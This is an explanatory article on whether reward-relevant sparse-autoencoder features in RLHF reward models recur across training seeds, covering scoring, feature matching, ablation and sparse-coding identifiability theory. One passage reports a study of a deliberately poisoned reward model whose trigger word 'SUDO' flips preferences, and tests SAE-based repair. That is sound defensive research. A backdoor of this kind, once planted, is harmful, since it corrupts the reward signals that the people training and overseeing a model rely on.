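# When are reward-relevant features identifiable across separately trained sparse dictionaries?

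## What are reward models and sparse autoencoders, and when do two features count as the same?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train it on pairs of responses that people have compared, then use its scores to train a language model to give the kind of response people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If one response scores 1.2 and another 3.4, a developer can't tell from the scores alone whether accuracy, length or flattery made the difference.

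Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one of the main tools for finding out. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector, the list of numbers a larger network computes at some layer while processing a text, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called its dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a feature. A feature has a fixed direction and, on each input, an activation that measures how much of that direction is present. Researchers hope a feature will respond to something a person can name, such as an apology or a line of code. A feature is reward-relevant if removing or changing it alters the reward model's score.

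An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed, and a different seed can lead to a different dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs, alongside the theoretical problem of identifiability. A feature is identifiable if every training run that fits the data must produce it, apart from differences of order, sign and scale. If a feature is not identifiable, a finding such as "this model rewards flattery" may describe one run of the SAE rather than the reward model.

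### From a language model to a score

A language model turns a text into hidden states, one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and an output layer turns those into predictions of the next token. To make a reward model, developers usually replace that output layer with one that produces a single number from the hidden state of the last token. *CRISP* (2026) writes the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ as

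$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h_{\text{last}} + b,$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is that hidden state, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ along with the rest of the network. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design.

Training needs a link between scores and human choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as

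$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a one-point lead gives 0.73, and a two-point lead gives 0.88. For each pair in the data, training lowers $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response people chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected.

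Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Take any function $f$ of the prompt and add it to every score, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Then

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + f(x) - r(x,y_2) - f(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

and every predicted preference stays where it was. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ by such an $f(x)$. Comparison data can't choose between them. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met the problem when they combined the scores of several reward models: a median or a minimum means nothing if each model carries its own offset for each prompt. Their remedy was an extra penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. Stretching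 the scores is another matter. Doubling them all turns a preference of 0.73 into one of 0.88, so the size of a difference does carry meaning.

Suppose a feature responds to medical questions and adds two points to the score of every answer to them. Removing it would lower all those scores but change no preference between two answers to the same question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility, and the same caution applies to any feature's share of that score. Preference comparisons constrain only a feature's share of the score difference between two responses to the same prompt.

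### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers. The SAE's encoder multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function $\varphi$ that sets most of the results to zero. The outcome is the code $z$, which holds one activation per feature. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code:

$$z = \varphi(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j} z_j\, a_j.$$

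Here $a_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, one column of the decoder matrix. The width of the dictionary is its number of features, normally several times $d$. Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, with some mechanism in the design to keep the code sparse. A code is $k$-sparse if it has at most $k$ active features.

The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds $\lambda \sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss, so that every unit of activation has a price.
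- TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one; after training, a fixed threshold takes over.
- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their size.

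Researchers have applied SAEs to reward models in more than one way. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) runs a reward model's hidden states through an SAE and averages the codes over the response tokens. (Its "unstable features" are features that shift when someone rewords the text. Here the term means features that have a match in almost none of the other training runs.) Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the SAE into the reward model itself. They train a TopK SAE on a language model's activations over general text, then remove the later layers and compute the score directly from the code, as $r = \sum_i w_i z_i$. Their dictionary is 16 times as wide as the hidden state, and $k$ is 3/64 of the hidden state's width, so a hidden state of 4,096 numbers gives 65,536 features with 192 active at a time. The difference in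 score between two responses is then the sum of the terms $w_i(z_i - z_i')$, and any feature with the same activation on both contributes nothing.

### Order, sign and scale

Two dictionaries can have different weight matrices and still produce the same reconstructions. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this with a shuffled SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Reordering the features of a trained SAE, while keeping each feature's encoder weights with its decoder direction, leaves every reconstruction unchanged because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Feature 12 in one run therefore has no particular relationship to feature 12 in another.

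A feature's scale is also arbitrary. The term $z_j a_j$ keeps its value if the direction doubles in length and the activation halves. Many SAEs remove this freedom by fixing every direction at length one. In SAEs that don't, a feature's weight in the score has no fixed meaning by itself, because it has to double when the activation halves. The product $w_i z_i$ stays the same. The same argument applies to sign, because $(-z_j)(-a_j) = z_j a_j$.

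In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) define dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ as equivalent if $A' = APD$, where $P$ is a matrix that reorders the columns and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales them, possibly by negative factors. A feature's sign is arbitrary when feature activations can be negative, as they can in Song and colleagues' theory. Most trained SAEs allow only activations of zero or more, so a feature and its negative push the model's activation vector in opposite directions. Ignoring sign in these SAEs therefore counts features with opposite effects as the same.

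### Matching two dictionaries

Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of length:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The simplest way to compare dictionaries is best-match: for each feature in the first, find the most similar feature in the second. Several features may then land on the same partner. One-to-one matching forbids this, and the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Averaging over that pairing gives the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, which Song and colleagues proposed as a standard score:

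$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $n$ is the width and $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings.

A toy case shows how the choices matter. Let dictionary A hold $a_1 = (1,0,0)$, $a_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $a_3 = (0,0,1)$, and let dictionary B hold $b_1 = (0,0,-2)$, $b_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $b_3 = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The absolute cosine similarities are:

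| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Best-match pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$, and $a_3$ with $b_1$, for an average of (0.8 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.80. One-to-one matching can use $b_2$ only once. Pairing it with $a_1$ would leave $a_2$ with a score of zero, so the best total comes from pairing $a_1$ with $b_3$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_1$. That makes PW-MCC (0.6 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.73. The pair $a_3$ and $b_1$ counts as a perfect match although $b_1$ is twice as long, points in the opposite direction and is in a different position. If signs were kept, that pair would score −1, the best pairing would change, and the average would fall to 0.53.

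Researchers often want a count of shared features as well as an average, and the usual cut-off for a match is a cosine similarity of 0.7. In the toy case, two of A's three features pass under best-match and only one under one-to-one matching, even though PW-MCC is above 0.7. The choice of method seems to matter less for real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that switching between the two left their fraction of shared features essentially unchanged. Their test is stricter than a single cut-off because a feature must have the same partner whether it is matched by encoder or decoder weights, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best match, the fraction above 0.7 and the stricter count side by side. This is sensible because "percentage of shared features" alone could mean either of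 the last two.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are rarely that close, since their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. Taking the best pairing among thousands of features raises the average expected by chance, so *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, computes the same score for two random dictionaries as a baseline. But a cosine of 0.7 is still far from identity. Two features can each have that cosine with a third and be at right angles to each other. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example from an image model. Five features from a dictionary trained by the paper's own method all had cosines above 0.7 with a single "beer bottle" feature in an ordinary SAE, yet they responded to different things, including bottle necks, bubbles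 and beer in glasses.

In a reward model, two features that match by cosine similarity can still move the score in opposite directions. Suppose the SAE reads the final hidden state and the reward head has weights $w$, so that one unit of a feature with direction $a$ changes the score by $w \cdot a$. If $w = (0.5, -1)$, features with directions $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.7, 0.714)$ match at a cosine similarity of 0.7, but one unit of the first raises the score by 0.5 and one unit of the second lowers it by 0.36.

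An average also does not show which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates, for each feature, the probability that a similar one appears in an independently trained SAE. A feature is stable if it has a match in nearly all the other runs.

### Directions, codes and truth

The comparisons so far cover only directions. Two runs could learn the same directions and still differ in when each feature is active and how strongly, and a feature's share of a score depends on its activation. Choi and colleagues measure agreement in directions and in activations separately. Their MCC is the correlation between activations, whereas Song and colleagues' MCC compares directions. In one of their simulations, with 3,072 true features (the directions used to generate the data), a ReLU SAE recovered the directions with an average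 similarity of 0.98, but its activations correlated with the true ones at only 0.83. Keeping the dictionary fixed and solving for the best activations for each input raised that correlation to 0.98, so most of the error came from the encoder, which estimates the activations in a single step.

Agreement between two dictionaries is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that their shared features are the model's own. If both dictionaries held exactly the model's features, they would be identical, so disagreement means that at least one has wrong, missing or extra features. A feature found in only one dictionary may still be real, because the other run may have missed it. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 80 true features and SAEs of width 160, the learned dictionaries matched the true features at 0.95 but each other at only 0.77, because the spare capacity gave each run several good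 candidates for the same true feature.

Both groups of researchers say that agreement doesn't establish truth, but it is decent evidence in simulations. Across Choi and colleagues' synthetic settings, agreement between seeds had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary, and the figure for activations was 0.99. However, those simulations switch each true feature on independently of the others, and features in real text may not be independent. Suppose that in the SAE's training data responses that cite sources are always formal in tone, and that the reward model represents the two properties by perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Rebuilding $u + v$ with two features gives an L1 penalty of 2. Using a single blended feature along $u + v$ reduces the penalty to 1.41, and in a TopK SAE it takes up one slot instead of two. The training loss therefore favours the blend whatever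 the seed, and the blend has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each true direction, enough to pass as a match for both. If the reward model rewards citations and ignores tone, an auditor could retrain the SAE ten times, find the same blended feature each time, and still wrongly conclude that the model rewards formality.

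## How do researchers decide that a feature matters to the reward?

Training an SAE produces thousands of features but doesn't show which ones affect the reward model's score. The most direct test is causal: remove a feature and score the text again. Two other methods need less computation. One estimates the same effect from gradients, and the other calculates it from the weights of the reward head. Many studies instead compare a feature's activation on chosen and rejected responses. This evidence is only correlational, because a feature can be more active on the responses people prefer even if the reward model ignores it.

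### Removing a feature and rescoring

Removing a feature is called ablation. Let $r(h)$ be the score that the later layers compute from the activation vector $h$. The effect of feature $j$ is

$$\Delta_j = r(h) - r(h - z_j a_j),$$

and a positive value means that the feature was raising the score. Since only score differences between responses to the same prompt carry meaning, the useful quantity is $\Delta_j$ on the chosen response minus $\Delta_j$ on the rejected one.

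Ablation needs a fresh run of the network for each feature, which is slow with tens of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient $\nabla_h r$, which lists how fast the score changes as each number in $h$ changes:

$$\Delta_j \approx z_j\; a_j \cdot \nabla_h r(h).$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradient, and each feature's effect then takes only a dot product to estimate. The estimate treats the later layers as linear, so it can miss large effects. Suppose a feature with activation $z$ adds $\min(z, 1)$ to the score, so activation above 1 has no further effect. At $z = 3$ the gradient is zero, and so is the estimate, although removing the feature would lower the score by 1. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient at several points as the activation is lowered to zero. At activations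 of 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75, the gradients are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the average is 0.25 and the estimate becomes 0.25 × 3 = 0.75.

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, used both methods in an early study of a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's HH data, a public set of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, on the preference model's own activations at six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), with about 32,000 features at each layer. They used attribution patching with four integrated-gradient steps to narrow the 32,000 features to 300 candidates, then ablated the candidates one at a time. This took about a hundredth of the compute needed to ablate every feature.

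One feature responded to "I don't know". Removing this feature raised the score of a response that people had chosen from 4.79 to 6.02. The feature was inactive on the rejected response, so the gap between the two scores also changed by 1.2 points. Among test answers that Riggs and Brinkmann wrote, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke.

Several other features responded to parts of URLs, such as "https", the slash and "com", and lowered the score. A response with a fake URL scored lower than one that gave an unrelated fact about Paris. Features that raised the score were sometimes just as superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France improved its score, and so did telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake.

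Ablating features usually removed only part of these differences. Removing the five most important URL features together didn't bring the URL responses level with the others. Removing four features tied to "Thank you. No problem!" lowered the scores of the padded answers, but only two fell to the score of the plain answer.

The gaps have several possible causes. An SAE can split one behaviour among many features, and the researchers may not have removed all of them. For repeated text, they found a second relevant feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.14 with the first. Their test sentences also differed in unintended ways, and punctuation alone changed the score. Part of an effect could also lie in what the SAE failed to reconstruct, especially in the later layers, where the SAEs fitted poorly and the features were harder to interpret. Riggs and Brinkmann suggested that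 the later layers of a reward model may not be sparse sums of features.

The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000, so it could have missed features that matter mainly in close comparisons. But the URL finding fits the training data. A reader of the post counted 940 pairs in which "https://" appeared only in the rejected response and 199 in which it appeared only in the preferred one. The counts for "I don't know" were closer, at 230 and 165.

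### Reading the effect from the reward head

Gradients are unnecessary if the SAE reads the same vector as a linear reward head. Write the activation vector as $h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j a_j + e$, where $e$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. The score is then

$$r = w \cdot h + b = (b + w \cdot b_{\text{dec}}) + \sum_j z_j\,(w \cdot a_j) + w \cdot e.$$

Each feature's contribution to the reward is its activation times $w \cdot a_j$, the alignment of its direction with the head's weights. Ablation and attribution patching give the same number here because a linear function has a constant gradient. The method is therefore causal, but it doesn't assign $w \cdot e$, the contribution of the SAE's reconstruction error, to any feature. That term can be large even when the SAE reconstructs $h$ well overall, because ordinary SAE training gives no special weight to the direction of $w$. The formula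 isn't reliable at earlier layers, since the layers in between can amplify, reverse or remove a direction's effect on the reward.

SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built, has no such error term because it computes the score directly from the code. Each feature adds exactly its activation times its weight. They trained the SAE at the middle layer of an ordinary Llama-3 language model, using only the last token of each sentence in about a billion tokens of web text, hoping to find features of whole passages instead of single words. They then froze the encoder and trained the layers below it, together with the reward head, on 80,000 preference pairs. The frozen encoder therefore reads activations that have changed since it learned its features, so a feature's meaning could drift. Zhang and colleagues labelled the features after this second stage, so their labels at least describe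 the finished model.

A version of SARM with about 4 billion parameters scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Llama-based reward model almost twice its size. When the researchers multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose while other scores hardly changed.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the benchmark score fell substantially, to 68.4. But the random version's reward score still splits exactly into one term per feature. This follows from the architecture and would hold even if the features meant nothing. Whether the features' labels are accurate is a separate question. To name the features, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of text that activated each one. One feature with a positive weight got the label "ethical considerations",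 although one of its examples was a polite offer to answer more questions.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

The cheapest measure needs only preference pairs and an SAE. For $N$ pairs, it is the average difference in a feature's activation between the chosen and the rejected response:

$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, z_j(x_i, y_{c,i}) - z_j(x_i, y_{r,i}) \,\big].$$

The score $r$ doesn't appear in this formula, so the formula would give the same result even if the reward head assigned the feature a weight of zero.

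Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a version of this measure to find safety features. They trained reward models based on Llama-3.2, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on the reward model's own activations, first on general text and then on the safety data. Let $S_j^+$ and $S_j^-$ be the feature's total activation over all chosen and all rejected responses. Its score is

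$$s_j = \frac{S_j^+ - S_j^-}{S_j^+ + S_j^- + C},$$

where $C$ is the average of $S_j^+ + S_j^-$ across all features. The constant keeps rare features from dominating the ranking. If $C = 100$, a feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, while one with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4. GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked features for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the highest rating.

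Feature labels can be imprecise. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as text that engages in or promotes harmful material, but its score of +0.59 means that it was more active on the responses people had chosen as safer. The feature may respond to any discussion of harm, including refusals.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects features by how often they are active rather than how strongly. It uses other researchers' published SAEs, trained on Gemma and Llama language models, so no reward model was involved in learning the features. It selects the 128 features whose frequency of activation is higher on chosen responses than on rejected ones by the largest margins, and the 128 with the largest margins in the other direction. A small network then learns to predict preferences from 256 numbers, each the dot product of the activation vector with one selected feature's direction.

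It predicted well, but the selected features made little difference:

| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Full activation vector | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Using random directions lowers accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Information about preferences seems to be spread so widely through these activations that almost any large set of directions captures most of it. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones that matter to the reward.

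Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, leave out the reward model altogether and study the preference data. They convert both responses in a pair to text embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning, and train a BatchTopK SAE on the difference between the two. Each of their seven datasets has its own SAE, with only 32 features, of which about four are active on a typical pair. The researchers then fit a logistic regression for each feature:

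$$P(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\, \ell),$$

where $y = 1$ if people preferred the first response and $\ell$ is the difference in length. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures the feature's association with the choice after taking length into account. This is an improvement on a plain difference in activation, because people often favour longer answers and many features go along with length.

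Movva and colleagues predicted preferences with an average AUC of 0.672 using all 32 features together. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A reward model they fine-tuned on the same data reached 0.766, so the features recovered about two thirds of its advantage over chance. Some of the preferences they found were worrying. For example, on LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. They state that their features correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

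### Testing the features that a comparison selects

A comparison can still help researchers choose which features to test by experiment. One option is to change the training examples on which a feature is strongest and train a new reward model. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. With 1,000 pairs swapped, accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

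Shi and colleagues used their 32 features to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, then swapped the labels on those pairs, which made up 5% of the data. In the smaller model, the safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the general chat score rose from 89.4 to 91.3. Swapping the labels on a random 5% instead gave a safety score of 92.8. The features can clearly be used to find training pairs that matter for safety. But the two responses in each pair differ in many ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the original reward model's score depended on any of the 32 features.

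Shi and colleagues tested that directly for a single feature, which responds to refusals and to discouragement of violence. Multiplying its activation by 5 raised the scores of chosen responses by an average of 1.04 points on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points on 20 chat pairs. Raising the chosen response's score changes a preference only if the rejected response's score doesn't rise with it. They give both scores for only one pair, where the chosen response's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected response's score stayed the same. The experiment is good evidence that this feature affects the score, but it didn't test the other 31 features.

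*Preference Instability in Reward Models* includes a control that these tests need: the same intervention on random features. The study trained Gated SAEs with 16,384 features on the activations of four reward models, then looked for small changes to a text that reverse a correct preference. Some changes were paraphrases, and others were added phrases such as "This response is helpful and safe". In one reward model that had been deliberately poisoned during training, the single word "SUDO" was enough. For each kind of change, the researchers selected the 200 features whose average activation rose the most, suppressed them, and counted how often the correct preference returned. In the poisoned model, the results were:

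| Change to the text | Selected features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 95.1% | 14.1% |
| Added phrase | 50.4% | 27.0% |
| Paraphrase | 35.4% | 34.8% |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word and probably for the added phrases. For paraphrases, they did no better than randomly chosen features. Without that comparison, a 35% repair rate would have looked like evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

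The intervention also lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs that the model had originally judged correctly, to 84.8% when it suppressed the features selected for paraphrases and to 86.7% when it suppressed random ones. Part of this loss may come from replacing the activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction before suppressing anything, which deletes whatever the SAE failed to capture.

### When features track something else

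Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a misleading association in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*. They collected solutions to reasoning problems, each with a reward from a reinforcement learning run, and selected 1,000 with high rewards and 1,000 with low ones. They trained a JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on a Llama language model's activations for these solutions. They used the rewards only to sort the solutions and didn't examine the inside of a reward model.

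A subset of the features separated the high-reward texts from the others well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, while the full code scored only 0.005. (This measure is close to 1 for tight, distinct clusters and close to 0 when there are none.) Most of the difference between the groups was in whether the solution was finished, which is a reason not to call the selected features signs of good reasoning. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward texts and 69% of the others. The high-reward texts were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning block alone separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. A classifier based on word frequencies, which used no activations, reached an AUC of 0.75 on new texts.

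Ablation can show that a reward model's score depends on a feature, but not whether the feature is labeled correctly. Suppose a feature responds to boxed answers but has been labeled "good reasoning". If removing it lowers the score, the score depends on the feature, but the label is still wrong. To check the label, a researcher has to vary the two properties separately, for example by scoring a sound argument without a boxed answer and a bad argument with one.

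Movva and colleagues found a similar problem in one of their datasets, where emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggested that people disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to their questions. Hostility to environmentalism was an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on this data could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

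### Comparisons between dictionaries

Most of these studies involve more than one SAE, but they compare how well the SAEs perform and not which features they contain:

| Study | Source of the SAE's training data | Other SAEs | What the study compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riggs and Brinkmann | Preference model | One for each of six layers | Fit and ease of interpretation |
| Zhang and colleagues | Language model | Other layers, widths and values of $k$ | Benchmark scores |
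| Shi and colleagues | Reward model | Other layers, widths and values of $k$ | Benchmark scores after data changes |
| Liu and colleagues | Language models | Published SAEs for other models and layers | Prediction accuracy |
| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | Four reward models | Separate SAEs for each model and layer | Detection and repair rates |
| Movva and colleagues | Text embeddings | One for each of seven datasets | People's preferences on selected features, with a language model as judge |
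| Nagilla and colleagues | Language model, on texts sorted by reward | One published general-purpose SAE | Separation of high- and low-reward texts |

Dictionaries that perform similarly don't necessarily have similar features. When Zhang and colleagues varied the dictionary's width from 8 to 32 times the size of the hidden state, their smaller model's benchmark score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9. The dictionaries might have shared most of their reward-relevant features, but very different dictionaries could also have produced such a narrow range, because random directions did almost as well as selected ones in *SparseRM*.

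Nagilla and colleagues come closest to testing whether a finding holds in a different dictionary, and theirs did not. When they ran the same texts through a general-purpose SAE for the same model and layer, no feature passed their threshold for separating the two groups. The 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. But the two SAEs were trained on very different texts, so the result can't show what changing only the seed would do. None of the five studies that build or examine reward models reports training a second SAE with the same settings and a new seed.

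## When do sparse coding and independent component analysis guarantee a unique answer?

For some kinds of data, we can use sparse coding theory or independent component analysis (ICA) to prove in advance whether a second training run must find the same features as the first. Sparse coding assumes that each data point uses only a few directions from a dictionary, while ICA assumes that the activations vary independently of one another.

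Put the data points side by side as the columns of a matrix $H$. Let the columns of $A$ be the directions of a dictionary and the columns of $Z$ the codes, so that $H = AZ$. Without further assumptions this factorisation has endless alternatives, because any invertible matrix $M$ gives another one:

$$AZ = (AM)(M^{-1}Z).$$

Suppose the data points are $(2,0)$ and $(0,3)$. A dictionary with directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ reproduces each point with one active feature. A dictionary with directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ also reproduces both points, but $(0,3)$ needs two active features, with activations of −3 and 3. If each point may use only one feature, the dictionary's two directions must be those of the data points. This rules out the second dictionary, since $(0,3)$ is not a multiple of either of its directions.

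### Conditions that make codes unique

A dictionary wider than the dimension of its data has a further ambiguity. Even when the directions are known, each data point has infinitely many codes, and sparsity has to single one out. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, use the spark condition for this. A dictionary satisfies it if two different $k$-sparse codes never produce the same vector:

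$$Az = Az' \ \text{ with } z, z' \text{ both } k\text{-sparse} \;\Rightarrow\; z = z'.$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse codes has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. In a dictionary with at least $2k$ features, the condition therefore means that every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, meaning that no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

Any two of the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ are independent, so 1-sparse codes are unique. With $k = 2$ the condition fails, because $(2,2)$ is twice the third direction and also twice the sum of the other two. In $d$ dimensions no more than $d$ directions can be independent, so the condition requires $2k \le d$. When that holds, directions drawn at random satisfy the condition with probability one, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*.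 Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases.

Mutual coherence is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary:

$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|.$$

All $k$-sparse codes are unique if $k < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$, a standard bound that appears, for example, in *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, a paper on locating signals with sensors. The four long diagonals of a cube show that the bound can't be relaxed in general. They point along $(1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,-1)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1)$, and every pair has an absolute cosine of 1/3. The bound becomes $k < 2$, and 2-sparse codes do fail, because the first two directions and the last two have the same sum. (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*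 (2025), a paper on SAEs, gives the weaker requirement $\mu(k-1) < 1$. The cube's diagonals meet it with $k = 2$, so it can't be sufficient.)

The coherence test is hard to pass when many features are active. For $k = 64$, coherence must be below 1/127, or about 0.008, and even two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have an absolute cosine similarity above that. A dictionary that fails the test may still satisfy the spark condition.

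The restricted isometry property adds a margin for noise. It requires a number $\delta < 1$ such that, for every $2k$-sparse vector $z$,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \;\le\; \|Az\|^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

This implies the spark condition: if two $k$-sparse codes give the same vector, $A$ maps their difference to zero, and the left-hand inequality forces the difference to be zero. For two unit directions in the plane with cosine $c > 0$, the smallest $\delta$ is $c$. If $c = 0.99$, 1-sparse codes are still unique in theory, but the codes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ produce vectors only 0.14 apart, so reconstruction error of that size makes them interchangeable. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that recovering codes from noisy data requires low coherence or a condition like restricted isometry, and that it is poorly understood whether SAE dictionaries satisfy either.

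### Finding an unknown dictionary

These conditions assume a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn the dictionary too. Hillar and Sommer proved that the spark condition is still enough, given suitable data. Suppose a dictionary $A$ of width $m$ satisfies it and generates data from sufficiently varied $k$-sparse codes. If any other dictionary $B$ of width $m$ reproduces every data point exactly with $k$-sparse codes, then $B$ has the same directions as $A$, apart from order, sign and scale, and its codes match the original ones after the corresponding adjustments.

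The theorem doesn't require $B$ to satisfy the spark condition or to be trained by any particular method. If two SAEs both satisfied the theorem's conditions, each would match $A$, and therefore the other, regardless of their seeds.

The proof uses supports. The support of a code is the set of features active in it. With $k = 1$ all data points from one feature lie on a line through the origin, and $B$ needs a direction along each such line. For larger $k$ the argument has two steps:

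1. Take all the data points with one support $S$. They fill a $k$-dimensional subspace, the span of the directions in $S$. Dictionary $B$ may assign them different supports, but it has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports of size $k$ to choose from. If there are $k\binom{m}{k}$ points, at least $k$ of them must share a support in $B$. When any $k$ of the points are linearly independent, those $k$ points span the whole subspace, so one of $B$'s subspaces has to coincide with it.
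2. Intersect the subspaces. In three dimensions with $k = 2$, the plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$ meets the plane through $a_1$ and $a_3$ in a single line, the line of $a_1$. Since $B$ has the same planes, they meet in the same lines, and its directions must lie along them. For larger $k$, repeated intersections reduce the dimension one step at a time until only single directions remain.

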